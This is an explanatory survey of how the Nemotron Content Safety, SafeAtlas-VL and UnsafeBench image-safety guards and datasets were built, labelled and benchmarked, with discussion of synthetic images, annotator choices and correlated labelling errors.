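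## Nemotron Content Safety and its reliance on real photographs

NVIDIA released two guards in 2026, Nemotron 3 Content Safety in March and Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety in June. Like Google's ShieldGemma 2, both are further-trained versions of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Google could use Imagen to generate pictures of a given kind of harm for ShieldGemma 2's training data, while NVIDIA mostly had people find real pictures.

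The Nemotron guards take a prompt, an optional image and an optional response. They return one label for the user's input and another for the response, but don't label the image separately. Version 3.5 also accepts a policy written by the developer and can write short reasoning before giving its labels.

### Where the images came from

The model card for the March guard, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model*, lists real images from the company's ThreatOps team and from Nemotron VLM Dataset V2, a public dataset for training vision-language models. NVIDIA took only safe images from the public dataset. The June card, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), lists internal data, Wikimedia and the same public dataset as sources. Neither card explains how the company got its internal images or what they show.

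Wikimedia hosts the pictures on Wikipedia, and most of its files have licences that permit reuse. But an encyclopedia's picture of a rifle is usually sharp and centred, while the rifle in a user's phone snapshot may be in a dim corner. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, NVIDIA's paper on the June guard, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they used a small number of approved sources, which may overrepresent some image styles, places and everyday settings.

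Nemotron 3 had about 86,000 training samples. Some are text-only examples from an older NVIDIA dataset, so the number with a picture is lower, but NVIDIA doesn't report it. The number of different pictures may be lower still, because translated samples can share a picture. According to NVIDIA's launch post, *Nemotron 3 Content Safety 4B* (2026), people annotated the image examples in English and Google Translate converted the text into other languages. If every example appeared in all 12 languages, 1,000 photographs would produce 12,000 samples.

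Translation also limits what the guard can learn from those samples. In the same post, NVIDIA notes that a swastika beside a text about a celebration may be acceptable in an Indian context, while the same pairing in German could be incitement to hatred. A translated example presumably keeps the label of its English original, which would train the guard to ignore the language. NVIDIA included culturally adapted examples, but they came from its text dataset.

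### How annotators built an example

Singh and colleagues describe three ways of working, which gave the annotators different amounts of material to start from:

| Setup | What the annotator received | What the annotator did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A machine-written prompt and a caption describing a suitable picture | Searched approved sources for a matching picture |
| 2 | A real picture | Rejected it or wrote a prompt for it |
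| 3 | A list of approved sources | Chose a harm category, found a picture and wrote a prompt |

In the first setup, annotators only had to find a picture, but they worked 25–30% more slowly than in the second because they struggled to find pictures that matched the captions. For a caption such as "a teenager vaping behind a school bus", approved sources may have plenty of pictures of teenagers, vapes and school buses, but none with all three. The annotators often had to use a different image.

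This setup resembles Google's pipeline, except that a person searches for pictures instead of Imagen generating them, so the slowdown gives a rough idea of how much time it takes to find real pictures to order. An annotator who finished 100 examples a day with the second setup would finish 70 to 75 with the first. But the second setup has its own bias towards pictures with an obvious link to harm, because annotators discarded those that didn't suggest a meaningful safety-related prompt.

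After the annotator accepted an image and a prompt, three vision-language models wrote candidate responses. The same annotator then labelled the prompt, the image and the response. Doubtful labels found in a quality check went back to the annotator for correction, and a final audit sampled 10% of the annotations.

Labelling all the parts together lets the annotator judge the response alongside the picture. But each example had only one annotator, so NVIDIA couldn't measure how often two people would agree, and Singh and colleagues don't report how many labels the checks changed. In the second and third setups, the annotators also labelled prompts they had written themselves. Someone who writes "How do I get over this?" for a photograph of a fence knows whether they meant to commit a burglary or fetch a lost football. The label may therefore depend on an intention that a guard can't infer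 from the words or the picture.

### The pictures annotators could skip

NVIDIA told annotators to ignore samples with very graphic images. They could mark such an image as unusable and tick a box with the reason. This protection is sensible, since Spence and DeMarco found higher distress among moderators who saw disturbing content daily.

Skipping also removes the most graphic pictures from the training set. If annotators open 1,000 pictures of violence and skip the 100 most graphic, the guard trains on the remaining fistfights, bruises and raised weapons. It may still flag a mutilated body, since Gemma 3 can probably recognise one and milder injuries look somewhat similar, but it has few or no human-labelled examples of the worst pictures.

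The rule also removes harmless examples. A nursing student might upload a photograph of an open abdomen and ask which organ is visible. If an annotator skips the picture, the training set loses a safe example that could have taught the guard not to flag surgery. The guard could therefore miss some violations and flag some legitimate questions when images are graphic.

NVIDIA's tests may not reveal this problem. Each card lists about 6,000 test samples, largely from the same sources as the training data. If annotators followed the same rule for the test samples, both sets lack the most graphic pictures. NVIDIA should be able to use the tick boxes to count how many images annotators skipped and why, but it hasn't published the numbers or defined "very graphic".

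Google avoided this trade-off in its training set by having Gemini label the pictures. NVIDIA could have sent the skipped pictures to a model too, but in its cards it mentions model judges only for some of the synthetic data.

### What the synthetic data was for

According to the launch post, synthetic data makes up about 10% of the training data for Nemotron 3, or roughly 8,600 samples. This figure probably counts only examples from NVIDIA's separate pipeline for synthetic data, because more than 10% of the examples must have some machine-made part. Models wrote the responses in the human-annotated examples, Google Translate produced most of the language versions, and some of the prompts were machine-written.

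That pipeline was most important for producing safe inputs followed by unsafe responses, which were rare among the human-annotated samples. For example, a user might photograph the bottles under a sink and ask, "Which of these should I use on the bathroom tiles?", and the assistant might recommend mixing the bleach with the ammonia cleaner. The picture and question are harmless, but following the advice could poison someone.

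If such cases are missing from the training data, a guard can learn to mark the response as safe whenever the input is safe, and it will almost never be wrong in training. It would then be of little use as a response classifier, because it would repeat the prompt label. Adding the bathroom example makes this shortcut fail, so the guard has to judge the response itself.

NVIDIA also used the pipeline to:

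- rephrase prompts in other English dialects or tones, and responses for other cultures
- write responses in the voice of different personas
- produce varied refusals
- create jailbreak prompts and images

Singh and colleagues describe an eight-stage pipeline for version 3.5, from collecting seed material to labelling. They used it mainly for refusals and jailbreaks, and recommend it for harms that are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to write about.

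According to both cards, four models wrote responses: Qwen 235B, Gemma 3 27B, Mixtral 8x22B and an internal 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model that NVIDIA had trained to give unsafe answers. The internal model served the same purpose as Meta's jailbroken Llamas. Qwen 235B, Gemma 3 27B and Pixtral 12B judged some of the synthetic examples.

NVIDIA used Qwen and Gemma both to generate answers and to judge them, and it doesn't report whether it stopped a model from judging its own answers. A model that wrongly treats two cleaning products as safe to mix could generate the dangerous advice and then approve it.

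No published result shows whether the examples that pair a safe input with an unsafe response worked for images. NVIDIA does not report results for a version trained without them. Singh and colleagues note that public benchmarks with labelled responses to image prompts are scarce, and the two image benchmarks they used to test harm detection include no responses.

### What the 99% figure covers

Singh and colleagues report that 99% of the training images in the human-annotated part of the version 3.5 data are "real photographs or text on a plain background". The June card lists internal data and Wikimedia as sources of real images, which is consistent with this, but it doesn't give the figure.

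The 99% figure supports the claim that image generators produced at most about 1% of the pictures in this part of the data. It doesn't show that 99% are real photographs, because a threat typed in black letters on a white square would also count towards the 99%, and the paper doesn't separate such images from photographs. If they made up a third of the set, only about two thirds of the images would be photographs.

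The figure also leaves out the rest of the training set. The launch post for Nemotron 3 mentions synthetic jailbreak images but doesn't specify whether an image generator made them or software rendered text. The documents in Nemotron VLM Dataset V2 are also a separate source. In its report on the vision-language model Nemotron Nano V2 VL, NVIDIA (2025) says the data behind that set includes synthetic tables, which look nothing like generated photographs.

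Singh and colleagues prefer real images because they consider generated ones a weakness of two public datasets, VLGuard and MM-SafetyBench. They believe generated images make up much of both datasets and tend to be blurry, too coarse, and less culturally detailed than the images users actually upload.

The first two complaints depend on the generator. Image generators have improved since the datasets were made in 2023 and 2024, so blur is a weak argument against a set made today. The complaint about cultural detail may remain valid for longer, because a generator asked for "a family kitchen" can keep returning the same sort of kitchen. The paper doesn't test replacing photographs with generated images, so NVIDIA's preference is a reasonable judgement rather than a measured result.

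### The released dataset

NVIDIA released training data along with version 3.5, which neither Meta nor Google did for their vision guards. Singh and colleagues list the sources roughly from largest to smallest:

| Source | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Human-annotated image examples | English examples from several sources, including Wikimedia, translated into 12 languages, with machine-written reasoning |
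| Nemotron Safety Guard Dataset v3 | Safe and unsafe text in 12 languages |
| Nemotron VLM Dataset V2 | Safe documents, charts and diagrams |
| CantTalkAboutThis | Pairs of a policy and a verdict, for fields such as healthcare and finance |
| Synthetic examples | Jailbreaks, rare violations and refusals |

The human-annotated examples rank first and the synthetic ones last, which fits NVIDIA's account of a mostly human-sourced dataset. But the paper doesn't give the size of any source, so we can't tell how much larger the first is than the last.

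Singh and colleagues present the list as the composition of both the released dataset and the full training set, but they state elsewhere that licences and privacy restrictions prevented them from releasing some of the training and test data. Real photographs tend to cause both licensing and privacy problems. The privacy subcard of NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* confirms that the company used personal data to create the March guard. It lists consent as unknown for data from outside sources and states that NVIDIA knows the provenance of every training dataset.

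Qwen3.5 397B wrote the reasoning in the human-annotated examples, and a smaller Qwen model shortened it. A person might therefore have labelled a picture as unsafe for one reason while Qwen3.5 397B gave another. Reasoning didn't reliably improve the guard's verdicts. In one test of custom policies, it lowered F1 on the safety policies from 0.91 to 0.86 but raised it on tax policies from 0.86 to 0.89.

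### Harmless documents as training data

A guard for a workplace assistant will receive far more images of invoices and charts than of weapons. Some workplace documents look risky. A scanned application form, for example, has a name, an address and a signature, so a guard trained to protect private information may flag it even if the user only wants to know the date.

To reduce such mistakes, NVIDIA added safe images of documents, charts and graphs from Nemotron VLM Dataset V2, paired with requests for information from them. The dataset has more than 8 million samples. Nemotron 3's training set has 86,000 in total, so NVIDIA used at most about 1% of the dataset.

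NVIDIA then measured false positives on three benchmarks designed to test general vision-language models, MMMU (college-level questions about images), DocVQA (questions about document images) and AI2D (educational diagrams). It assumed every item was safe, so it counted every flag as a false positive. Singh and colleagues ran the same tests on Llama Guard 4.

| Benchmark | Items | Nemotron 3 | Nemotron 3.5 | Llama Guard 4 |
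|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 10,500 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| DocVQA | 5,188 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| AI2D | 3,088 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Version 3.5 wrongly flagged about 315 MMMU items, 311 documents and 3 diagrams. Its false-positive rate averages 3.0% across the three benchmarks, compared with 2.6% for Llama Guard 4. When all 18,776 items are pooled, however, version 3.5 has the lower rate, at 3.4% compared with 3.8%. Neither guard is clearly better overall, so developers should look at the benchmark closest to their own traffic.

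On documents, Llama Guard 4 made a quarter as many mistakes in that comparison, even though NVIDIA had added documents specifically to avoid them. Singh and colleagues suggest that documents can resemble privacy-sensitive content and call for more targeted data. Another possible explanation is that Llama Guard 4 flags less in general, which would lead to fewer false alarms on forms and would fit with the many harmful image prompts it misses.

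The tests may also overlap with the training data. Much of NVIDIA's Nemotron VLM Dataset V2 comes from a training stage whose sources include AI2D and DocVQA. NVIDIA doesn't specify which parts of the dataset it used for the guards, so they may have trained on pictures from the same collections. But Llama Guard 4 had the same low rate on AI2D, so the main reason is probably that diagrams of food chains and volcanoes are easy to recognise as harmless.

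None of the three benchmarks consists of harmless pictures chosen because they look harmful, so the 3% false positive rate on MMMU doesn't measure how often the model wrongly flags such pictures, for example those of surgery or stage make-up.

### Scores on VLGuard

Nemotron 3 had an accuracy of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.87 on VLGuard's prompts with images, and version 3.5 reached 0.89 and 0.90. Singh and colleagues report lower F1 scores for other models: 0.75 for the original Gemma 3 4B, 0.65 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.35 for Llama Guard 3 Vision.

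Training therefore added 15 points to the base model's score. NVIDIA's score for Llama Guard 4 also looks fair to Meta, because Huang and colleagues had measured a recall of 48% for the same guard on VLGuard, with almost no false alarms, which gives an F1 of about 0.65.

NVIDIA doesn't report precision, recall or the false positive rate on VLGuard. Accuracy and F1 together only narrow them down. Let *TP* be the share of all items that are harmful and correctly flagged. For version 3.5, 11% of the items were wrong, so:

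- F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + 0.11) = 0.90, which gives *TP* ≈ 0.495.
- If every error was a false alarm, the guard flagged 0.11 / (1 − 0.495), or about 22%, of the safe items.
- If every error was a miss, the guard caught 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.11), or about 82%, of the harmful ones.

The published scores are compatible with a guard that flags a fifth of safe prompts and with one that flags none, which is a large difference. The real rate is probably somewhere in between.

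### The warning about generated images

NVIDIA warns in the explainability subcard for *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* that the model "may struggle to classify synthetically generated images", but gives no test result or explanation. The most likely reason is that the model's training data included few such images.

As with Llama Guard 3 Vision, this weakness would affect the screening of users' uploads. Meta's documentation rules out AI-generated images altogether, while NVIDIA warns that its guard is worse on them but doesn't say by how much, so developers have to measure the difference themselves.

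NVIDIA's guards were trained mostly on real images but did well on VLGuard, which relies heavily on synthetic images, according to Singh and colleagues. If that's right, the scores suggest that photographs can teach a guard to judge generated images too. But the guards may have got many of the synthetic items right from the wording of the prompt, and the paper doesn't give separate scores for photographs and generated images.

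Nemotron 3.5 and ShieldGemma 2 share a base model, which makes them a promising pair for studying the question. But Singh and colleagues left ShieldGemma 2 out of their comparison, and the two guards also differ in policy, dataset size and whether they read the prompt. A fair test would train two copies of Gemma 3 with the same prompts and labels, one on photographs and the other on generated versions of the same scenes.

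### Detailed documentation with some gaps

NVIDIA describes its annotation in more detail than Meta or Google, but its pages are sometimes inconsistent. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model*, a page in NVIDIA's API documentation, repeats the sample count, VLGuard scores and false positive rates of Nemotron 3 and omits Wikimedia from the image sources. The June card and the August paper give the same newer scores, so the API page is probably a lightly edited copy of the older card. The figure of 86,000 samples is therefore reliable only for Nemotron 3.

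The June card gives the size of the image data for version 3.5 only as "less than a million images". This matches the lowest band in the EU's training-data summary form, which developers of general-purpose AI models must publish. NVIDIA has published completed forms for Nemotron Nano V2 VL and for the "Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family", but neither lists the guards.

The completed forms show what such a summary would add:

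| Information | NVIDIA's guard documentation | EU form |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | Under a million; about 86,000 samples of all kinds for Nemotron 3 | Under 1 million, 1 million to 1 billion, or more |
| Share of synthetic data | About 10% for Nemotron 3 | No field |
| Types of synthetic data | Described in prose, without a clear answer on generated images | A box to tick for text, images, video and audio |
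| Models that made the synthetic data | Named | Named |
| How people labelled the examples | Three setups, with checks | No field |

The size bands are too wide to be of much use for a guard, since a developer with 1,000 photographs would tick the same box as one with 900,000. The field for synthetic data would be more informative, because NVIDIA would have to state whether any of that data consisted of images. It still wouldn't show how many images there were, or whether they were generated photographs or rendered sentences.

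## SafeAtlas-VL and its mix of web photographs and output from seven generators

Wang and colleagues describe nearly every step needed to trace a training image from its source to its label in SafeAtlas-VL, the research dataset they published in August 2026. Meta, Google and NVIDIA each leave out at least one such step for their own data. SafeAtlas-VL's training set has 746,895 images and 1,503,284 labelled instances. Each instance is a judgement of an image alone (228,727), a user's request about an image (528,916) or an assistant's answer (745,641).

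SafeAtlas-VL combines photographs from the web with images from seven generators. Models wrote all the requests and answers and assigned all the safety labels, and people checked samples.

### 238 million candidates

The team began with a much larger pool:

| Source | Images (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| News sites, social media, streaming services and literary material | 146.08 | 61.3% |
| Search engines | 38.05 | 16.0% |
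| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 27.27 | 11.4% |
| Image generators | 26.80 | 11.3% |

The first three rows aren't all photographs. Streaming services and literary material presumably supplied film stills and illustrations. Social media also has many AI-generated pictures, and none of the filters the team lists would remove them.

To make the generated images, the team assembled about 1.1 million prompts from four sources:

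- two existing collections of risky image prompts, T2I-RiskyPrompt and T2ISafety
- variations on the first collection, written by the models Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o
- 500,000 ordinary prompts from DiffusionDB, a public prompt collection, which Qwen3.5 rewrote to be safety-sensitive
- descriptions of harmful scenes, which the team also used later to filter the images

The rewriting kept each prompt's subject, setting and style. For example, "A watercolour of a harbour at dawn" might become a watercolour of smugglers unloading crates there. This gives the harmful scenes some of the variety of ordinary prompts. Google tried to achieve such variety for ShieldGemma 2 by combining attributes from attribute trees.

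SafeAtlas-VL uses pictures from seven generators (Ideogram, FLUX, DALL-E 3 and four versions of Stable Diffusion) to avoid overrepresenting one generator's look, which is a risk with Google's pictures because they all came from Imagen. Six of the seven generators date from 2022 to 2024, so many of the pictures may look dated next to what people upload now.

Each generator made four images for each prompt it received. If all seven had made images for every prompt, the pool would contain about 30.8 million generated images, 4 million more than it does. The team may have given some prompts to only some generators, or some generators may have refused prompts. The paper doesn't give refusal counts.

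### Matching pictures to descriptions of harm

After removing blurred, badly exposed and near-identical images, the team kept those that resembled a harmful scene. It measured resemblance with CLIP, a model that converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers. CLIP similarity measures how closely two of these lists point in the same direction, so a picture scores higher with a fitting description than with an unrelated one.

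GPT-4o and Qwen3.5 wrote more than 8,480 keywords and scene descriptions, about 154 for each of 55 narrow classes of harm. One description for theft is "An image of shoplifting in stores". The team compared every picture with each of these texts and kept the picture only if its best match scored above 0.3. They also used that match to assign the picture a class and one of 15 broader harm categories.

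Suppose a photograph of a man slipping a bottle into his coat in a shop scores 0.34 with the shoplifting description and lower with every other description. The team keeps it under theft. A photograph of a customer putting away her own phone at the till might score 0.31, so the team keeps that too, and a later step should label it safe. The team discards a photograph of a beach at sunset because it scores only 0.15 with its closest description.

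The filter therefore favours safe pictures that look somewhat like harmful ones, the safe examples guards most need. Of the image-only instances, 68% have the safest label even though they matched a description of harm. Because the filter compares the picture itself, it can also keep a graphic image with an innocent caption, which Google's caption filter would drop.

The drawback is that the texts determine what the dataset can contain. None of the 15 categories covers sexual content, though Meta's and Google's policies both do. In the published sample of texts, "An image of explicit nudity" is listed as a description for sexism, and all four sample keywords for the lending class are about PayPal. Some classes are also hard to depict. Defamation, for example, has only 259 of the 228,727 image-only instances.

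### Up to 16 conversations about each picture

Three vision-language models, Gemma, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V, wrote four requests for each picture, two of them under jailbreak instructions that pushed for harmful intent. They then wrote four answers to each request: one under a strict safety instruction, one with no special instruction and two under jailbreaks. A different model checked every item for relevance to the picture and the harm category.

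This produces the combinations that NVIDIA found rare in its human-annotated data, such as a harmless request with a harmful answer. But the requests are all machine-written, and each had to mention meaningful details of the picture. Real users often type "is this ok?" and rely on the image to supply the details.

### Two GPT models label the images

GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o each gave every image one of five safety levels and a harm category. The team kept only the images on which the two models agreed.

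Agreement is weaker evidence when two models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each model wrongly judges a share *p* of images on a simple safe-or-unsafe question, and that the correlation between their errors is ρ. Then

share on which both are wrong = *p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If each model's error rate *p* is 10% and the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 1% of the images, and about 1.2% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of the images, and about 6% of the agreed labels are wrong.

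Both annotators are OpenAI models, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. But replacing one with another company's model might not have helped much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. That study tested judgements about text, so the numbers for images could differ.

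Discarding images that the models label differently also removes difficult cases. If GPT-5.4 labels a picture of a stage fight safe and GPT-4o labels it violent, the picture is probably a useful borderline example, but the image-only part of the dataset excludes it. The paper doesn't report how many images the team discarded this way.

### Three guards vote on requests and answers

Three existing guards labelled the requests and answers, and this time the team kept the examples on which the guards disagreed. *LlavaGuard* had already presented labelling large image datasets as a use for its image guard.

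| Guard | Reads the image? | Possible votes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | No | Safe, controversial, unsafe |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Yes | Safe, unsafe |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Yes | Safe, unsafe |

There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible vote patterns. To rank them, the team ran the three guards on validation data from two public datasets, BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL, and counted how often each pattern occurred with an item that the dataset labelled unsafe. It then grouped the patterns into five levels:

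| Level | Requests labelled unsafe in the public data | Answers labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe core | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe leaning disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Unsafe leaning disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core | 96.5% | 96.6% |

Suppose a user uploads a half-completed prescription form and writes, "Forge the doctor's signature so I can get oxycodone." All three guards vote unsafe. A unanimous vote always puts a request at one end of the scale, so this one is "unsafe core".

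Another user uploads the same form and writes, "Can you finish this in the same handwriting?" Qwen3Guard receives only that sentence and labels the request safe. GuardReasoner-VL also receives the form and labels the request unsafe, while Llama Guard 4 mistakenly labels it safe. A majority vote would label the request safe. Under the team's method, the label depends on how often requests with this pattern of votes were unsafe in the public data. If about 56% were unsafe, the request is labeled "boundary uncertain". If only 21% were, it is labeled "safe leaning disputed".

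This is better than counting every vote equally, because the guards aren't equally accurate. Llama Guard 4 misses many harmful requests, so its "safe" vote should count for less than its "unsafe" vote, and the measured rates account for this.

### What people checked

The team's main audit covered 100 images from each of the 15 categories, with one request and one answer for each image. Reviewers judged 94.3% of these 4,500 items correct. They checked whether each item fitted its category and whether the request and answer fitted the picture. The result is reassuring about the pictures and the writing, but not about the five safety levels, which the reviewers didn't check.

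A separate study tested whether the levels are in the right order. Three annotators compared 500 pairs of items each and chose the riskier item or called the pair equal. For pairs with different labels, the results were:

| Distance between the labels | Same order as the labels | Judged equal | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 61.8% | 22.4% | 15.8% |
| Two or more levels | 80.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

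When the two items had the same label, annotators called them equally risky 67.6% of the time. So the order of the levels is broadly right, but neighbouring levels overlap a lot.

The labels did worst in the most direct check, in which five annotators assigned levels to 600 items. The dataset's label matched the annotators' most common choice for only 52.5% of items and was within one level of it for 83.8%, so about one label in six was off by at least two levels. Some of this disagreement reflects real ambiguity, since people find it hard to separate five grades of risk. But treating the labels as exact grades means training on a lot of noise.

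### Errors passed on by the labellers

A guard trained on these labels can average out some of that noise, because thousands of other examples can offset an occasional wrong vote from GuardReasoner-VL, such as one on a picture of a prescription. The team's 8-billion-parameter guard, SafeAtlas Guard 8B, matched the annotators' choice on 59.8% of the same 600 items and came within one level on 91.7%, so it did better than the labels it learned from.

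Averaging doesn't correct mistakes that all three guards make consistently. These end up in "safe core", where nothing marks them as doubtful. If the 2.7% and 6.6% rates from the public data also hold for SafeAtlas-VL, about 2,100 of its 78,570 safe-core requests and 9,400 of its 141,730 safe-core answers are harmful. The true numbers could be higher or lower, because the rates depend on labels that may be wrong. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by a text guard and traced 19.4% of them to mislabelled benchmark items.

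The guards are also more likely to miss some kinds of harm than others. Qwen3Guard can't detect a threat that depends on the picture. Llama Guard 4 can, but Meta doesn't support its use on AI-generated images, which make up part of SafeAtlas-VL. If GuardReasoner-VL misses a harmful request that depends on a generated picture, all three guards could therefore label it "safe".

Hossain and colleagues give a formula for how much independent evidence a group of *n* judges provides when the average correlation between their errors is ρ:

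effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Nobody has published ρ for these three guards. If it were 0.3, the three votes would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent votes. The researchers measured a similar value, 0.32, for three Gemini models on a text safety dataset.

Still, the labellers seem to have different strengths. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) compared the two guards that read images on a test mixing text-only and image items. GuardReasoner-VL scored higher on requests (80.0% against 77.5%), and Llama Guard 4 scored higher on answers (81.0% against 77.7%). Each score is the average of the F1 for content that should be allowed and the F1 for content that should be blocked.

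A stricter method is to have people settle the disagreements. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) accepted a label only when models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all agreed on the verdict and the categories, which settled 20,133 samples, and used experts to decide the rest. SafeAtlas-VL has almost 1.3 million labels for requests and answers, so a full expert review would be very expensive. Reviewing a few thousand unanimous "safe" votes would be feasible and would measure errors that the voting can't reveal.

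### SafeAtlas Guard against Meta's and NVIDIA's guards

Wang and colleagues used the dataset to train guards with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all based on the general model Qwen3-VL. They compared these with other guards on seven outside tests that include images. The table gives F1 for detecting unsafe items.

| Test | Llama Guard 3 Vision | Llama Guard 4 | Nemotron 3.5 | SafeAtlas Guard 8B |
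|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-V, requests | 37.9 | 42.5 | 81.2 | 86.9 |
| SPA-VL, requests | 52.5 | 60.6 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| VLGuard, requests | 35.6 | 63.9 | 88.2 | 94.1 |
| BeaverTails-V, answers | 34.4 | 51.8 | 74.0 | 79.1 |
| SPA-VL, answers | 40.3 | 52.0 | 73.8 | 76.2 |
| HarmImageTest, images alone | 0.0 | 26.4 | 49.5 | 68.4 |
| LlavaGuard test set, images alone | 0.0 | 18.3 | 43.0 | 71.7 |
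| Average of all seven | 28.7 | 45.1 | 69.8 | 79.7 |

The scores for the other guards look trustworthy because, on VLGuard, they are within two points of those Singh and colleagues reported for the same three models.

The average exaggerates SafeAtlas Guard 8B's lead because the last two tests use images without text, which Meta's guards aren't designed to judge and Nemotron doesn't label separately. On the other five tests, SafeAtlas Guard 8B averages 83.6 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 averages 79.2, which reduces the lead from 10 points to about 4. Llama Guard 4 is still far behind at 54.2.

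The comparison favours SafeAtlas Guard in two other ways. The team ranked the vote patterns with validation data from BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL, which supply four of the seven tests. It also chose a separate cut-off for SafeAtlas Guard on each test, using that benchmark's validation data where available, while the other multimodal guards used their built-in yes-or-no decisions. A lower cut-off can raise F1 considerably for a guard that misses many harmful items.

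The model card for *SafeAtlas Guard 4B* lists cut-offs from 15 to 75 on a 100-point risk scale, depending on the test, so a developer would need labelled examples from their own traffic to choose one. The card's scores and cut-offs also differ slightly from the paper's, so the released 4B model may not be exactly the one in the paper.

The 2-billion-parameter version averaged 79.1 on the seven tests, well above the 4-billion-parameter Nemotron, so model size doesn't explain the lead. The amount of training data could explain much of it, since NVIDIA's earlier Nemotron 3 was trained on only about 86,000 samples, but the base models and policies also differ.

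### No separate test of the generated images

Generated images made up 11.3% of the candidate pool, but the paper doesn't give their share of the final 746,895. If they passed the filters and sampling at the same rate as web pictures, the final set would include about 84,000 of them.

The actual share of generated images is probably higher. The team generated some of them from the same scene descriptions that it then used in the CLIP filter, so those were more likely to pass than a random picture from a news site. If generated images were five times as likely to pass as web photographs, they would make up 39% of the dataset. Removing near-duplicates would lower their share, because four images from one prompt can look much alike.

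The published ablations don't vary this share. One varied the amount of training data, and performance rose at first but flattened in the second half. Another compared ways of using the labels. Guards trained only on the two extreme levels averaged about 68 on 11 tests, four of them text-only, while guards trained on all five levels averaged about 78. The team credits the graded labels. But the two-level guards also weren't trained on any of the disputed examples, so some of the 10-point gain may come from training on borderline cases, whatever their labels.

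The results therefore show that a guard can do well after training on a mix of web and generated images, but they can't show whether the generated images helped, made no difference or did harm that the photographs outweighed. To find out, the team could train one guard on web images alone and another on the same number of images drawn from the mix, then test both on photographs.

### What has been released

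Outsiders can't easily run that experiment because the public files don't record whether an image is a photograph or a generated picture, or which generator made it, although Wang and colleagues kept that information during construction. They have released 1,000,000 of the training instances, covering 594,487 images, and a test set of 5,000 instances, and plan to release the rest later. Each record includes the image, any request and answer, the safety level, the category and, for requests and answers, the three guards' votes.

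SafeAtlas-VL includes the votes, so a developer who trusts Llama Guard 4 less than the team did, or who has better data for ranking the 12 patterns, can assign new levels without running the guards again.

To access the dataset, users need a Hugging Face account and must provide some information about themselves and agree to use the data only for lawful and responsible research, evaluation or education. Those terms don't clearly permit a company to train a commercial guard on the data. The code is public, and so are guard models trained on the dataset, including the 4B and 8B versions. The records give no source or licence for individual images, so a user can't trace a web photograph to its photographer.

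## UnsafeBench and whether guards judge photographs and generated images alike

A developer who trains a guard on either generated images or photographs assumes that it will also judge the other kind well. NVIDIA warns that its guard may struggle with generated images. Meta, Google and NVIDIA don't report separate scores for the two kinds of image, so their results can't confirm the assumption in either case.

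*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 images, roughly half of them generated. The scores are now dated, because the strongest model tested was GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, and most of the generated images came from Stable Diffusion.

### Gathering and labelling the images

UnsafeBench's 11 categories come from OpenAI's 2022 content policy for the image generator DALL·E. Some are broader than most guards' policies. For example, the political category includes ballot boxes, and the health category includes medical treatment.

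The researchers used the same 158 keywords to search LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned web images, and Lexica, a public gallery of generated images. Two of the authors labelled each picture as safe, unsafe or not applicable, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

"Not applicable" mostly meant blurry pictures or unreadable text. The team discarded these images, removing 29% of the generated images but only 13% of the web images. The generated half therefore has a smaller share of blurry or unreadable images than a guard would receive directly from a generator. The final set has 5,060 web images and 5,086 generated ones.

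The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of an image's origin. The same keyword can return different scenes from LAION-5B and Lexica, and the web images probably include some drawings, since the team mentions political cartoons and animated nudity in its category descriptions.

### How the classifiers scored

The table shows F1 for two categories. The first row, calculated from the published counts, gives the F1 of a classifier that flags every image.

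| Classifier | Images it learned from | Sexual, web | Sexual, generated | Violence, web | Violence, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | None | 0.817 | 0.757 | 0.565 | 0.619 |
| NudeNet | Collected | 0.650 | 0.596 | – | – |
| NSFW_Detector | Collected | 0.783 | 0.678 | – | – |
| Q16 | Collected | – | – | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | Undisclosed | 0.833 | 0.727 | – | – |
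| MultiHeaded | 800 generated | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.247 | 0.533 |
| LLaVA | General model | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.413 | 0.632 |
| InstructBLIP | General model | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.606 | 0.629 |
| GPT-4V | General model | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.712 |

In these two categories, the three classifiers trained on collected images did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated images, did worse on web images. Violence gives the cleaner comparison because similar shares of the web and generated images were unsafe (39% and 45%). In that category, MultiHeaded's F1 on web images was less than half its F1 on generated ones, which suggests that training only on generated images transfers poorly to web images. But MultiHeaded was trained on just 800 images across five kinds of harm, so a larger set might have transferred better.

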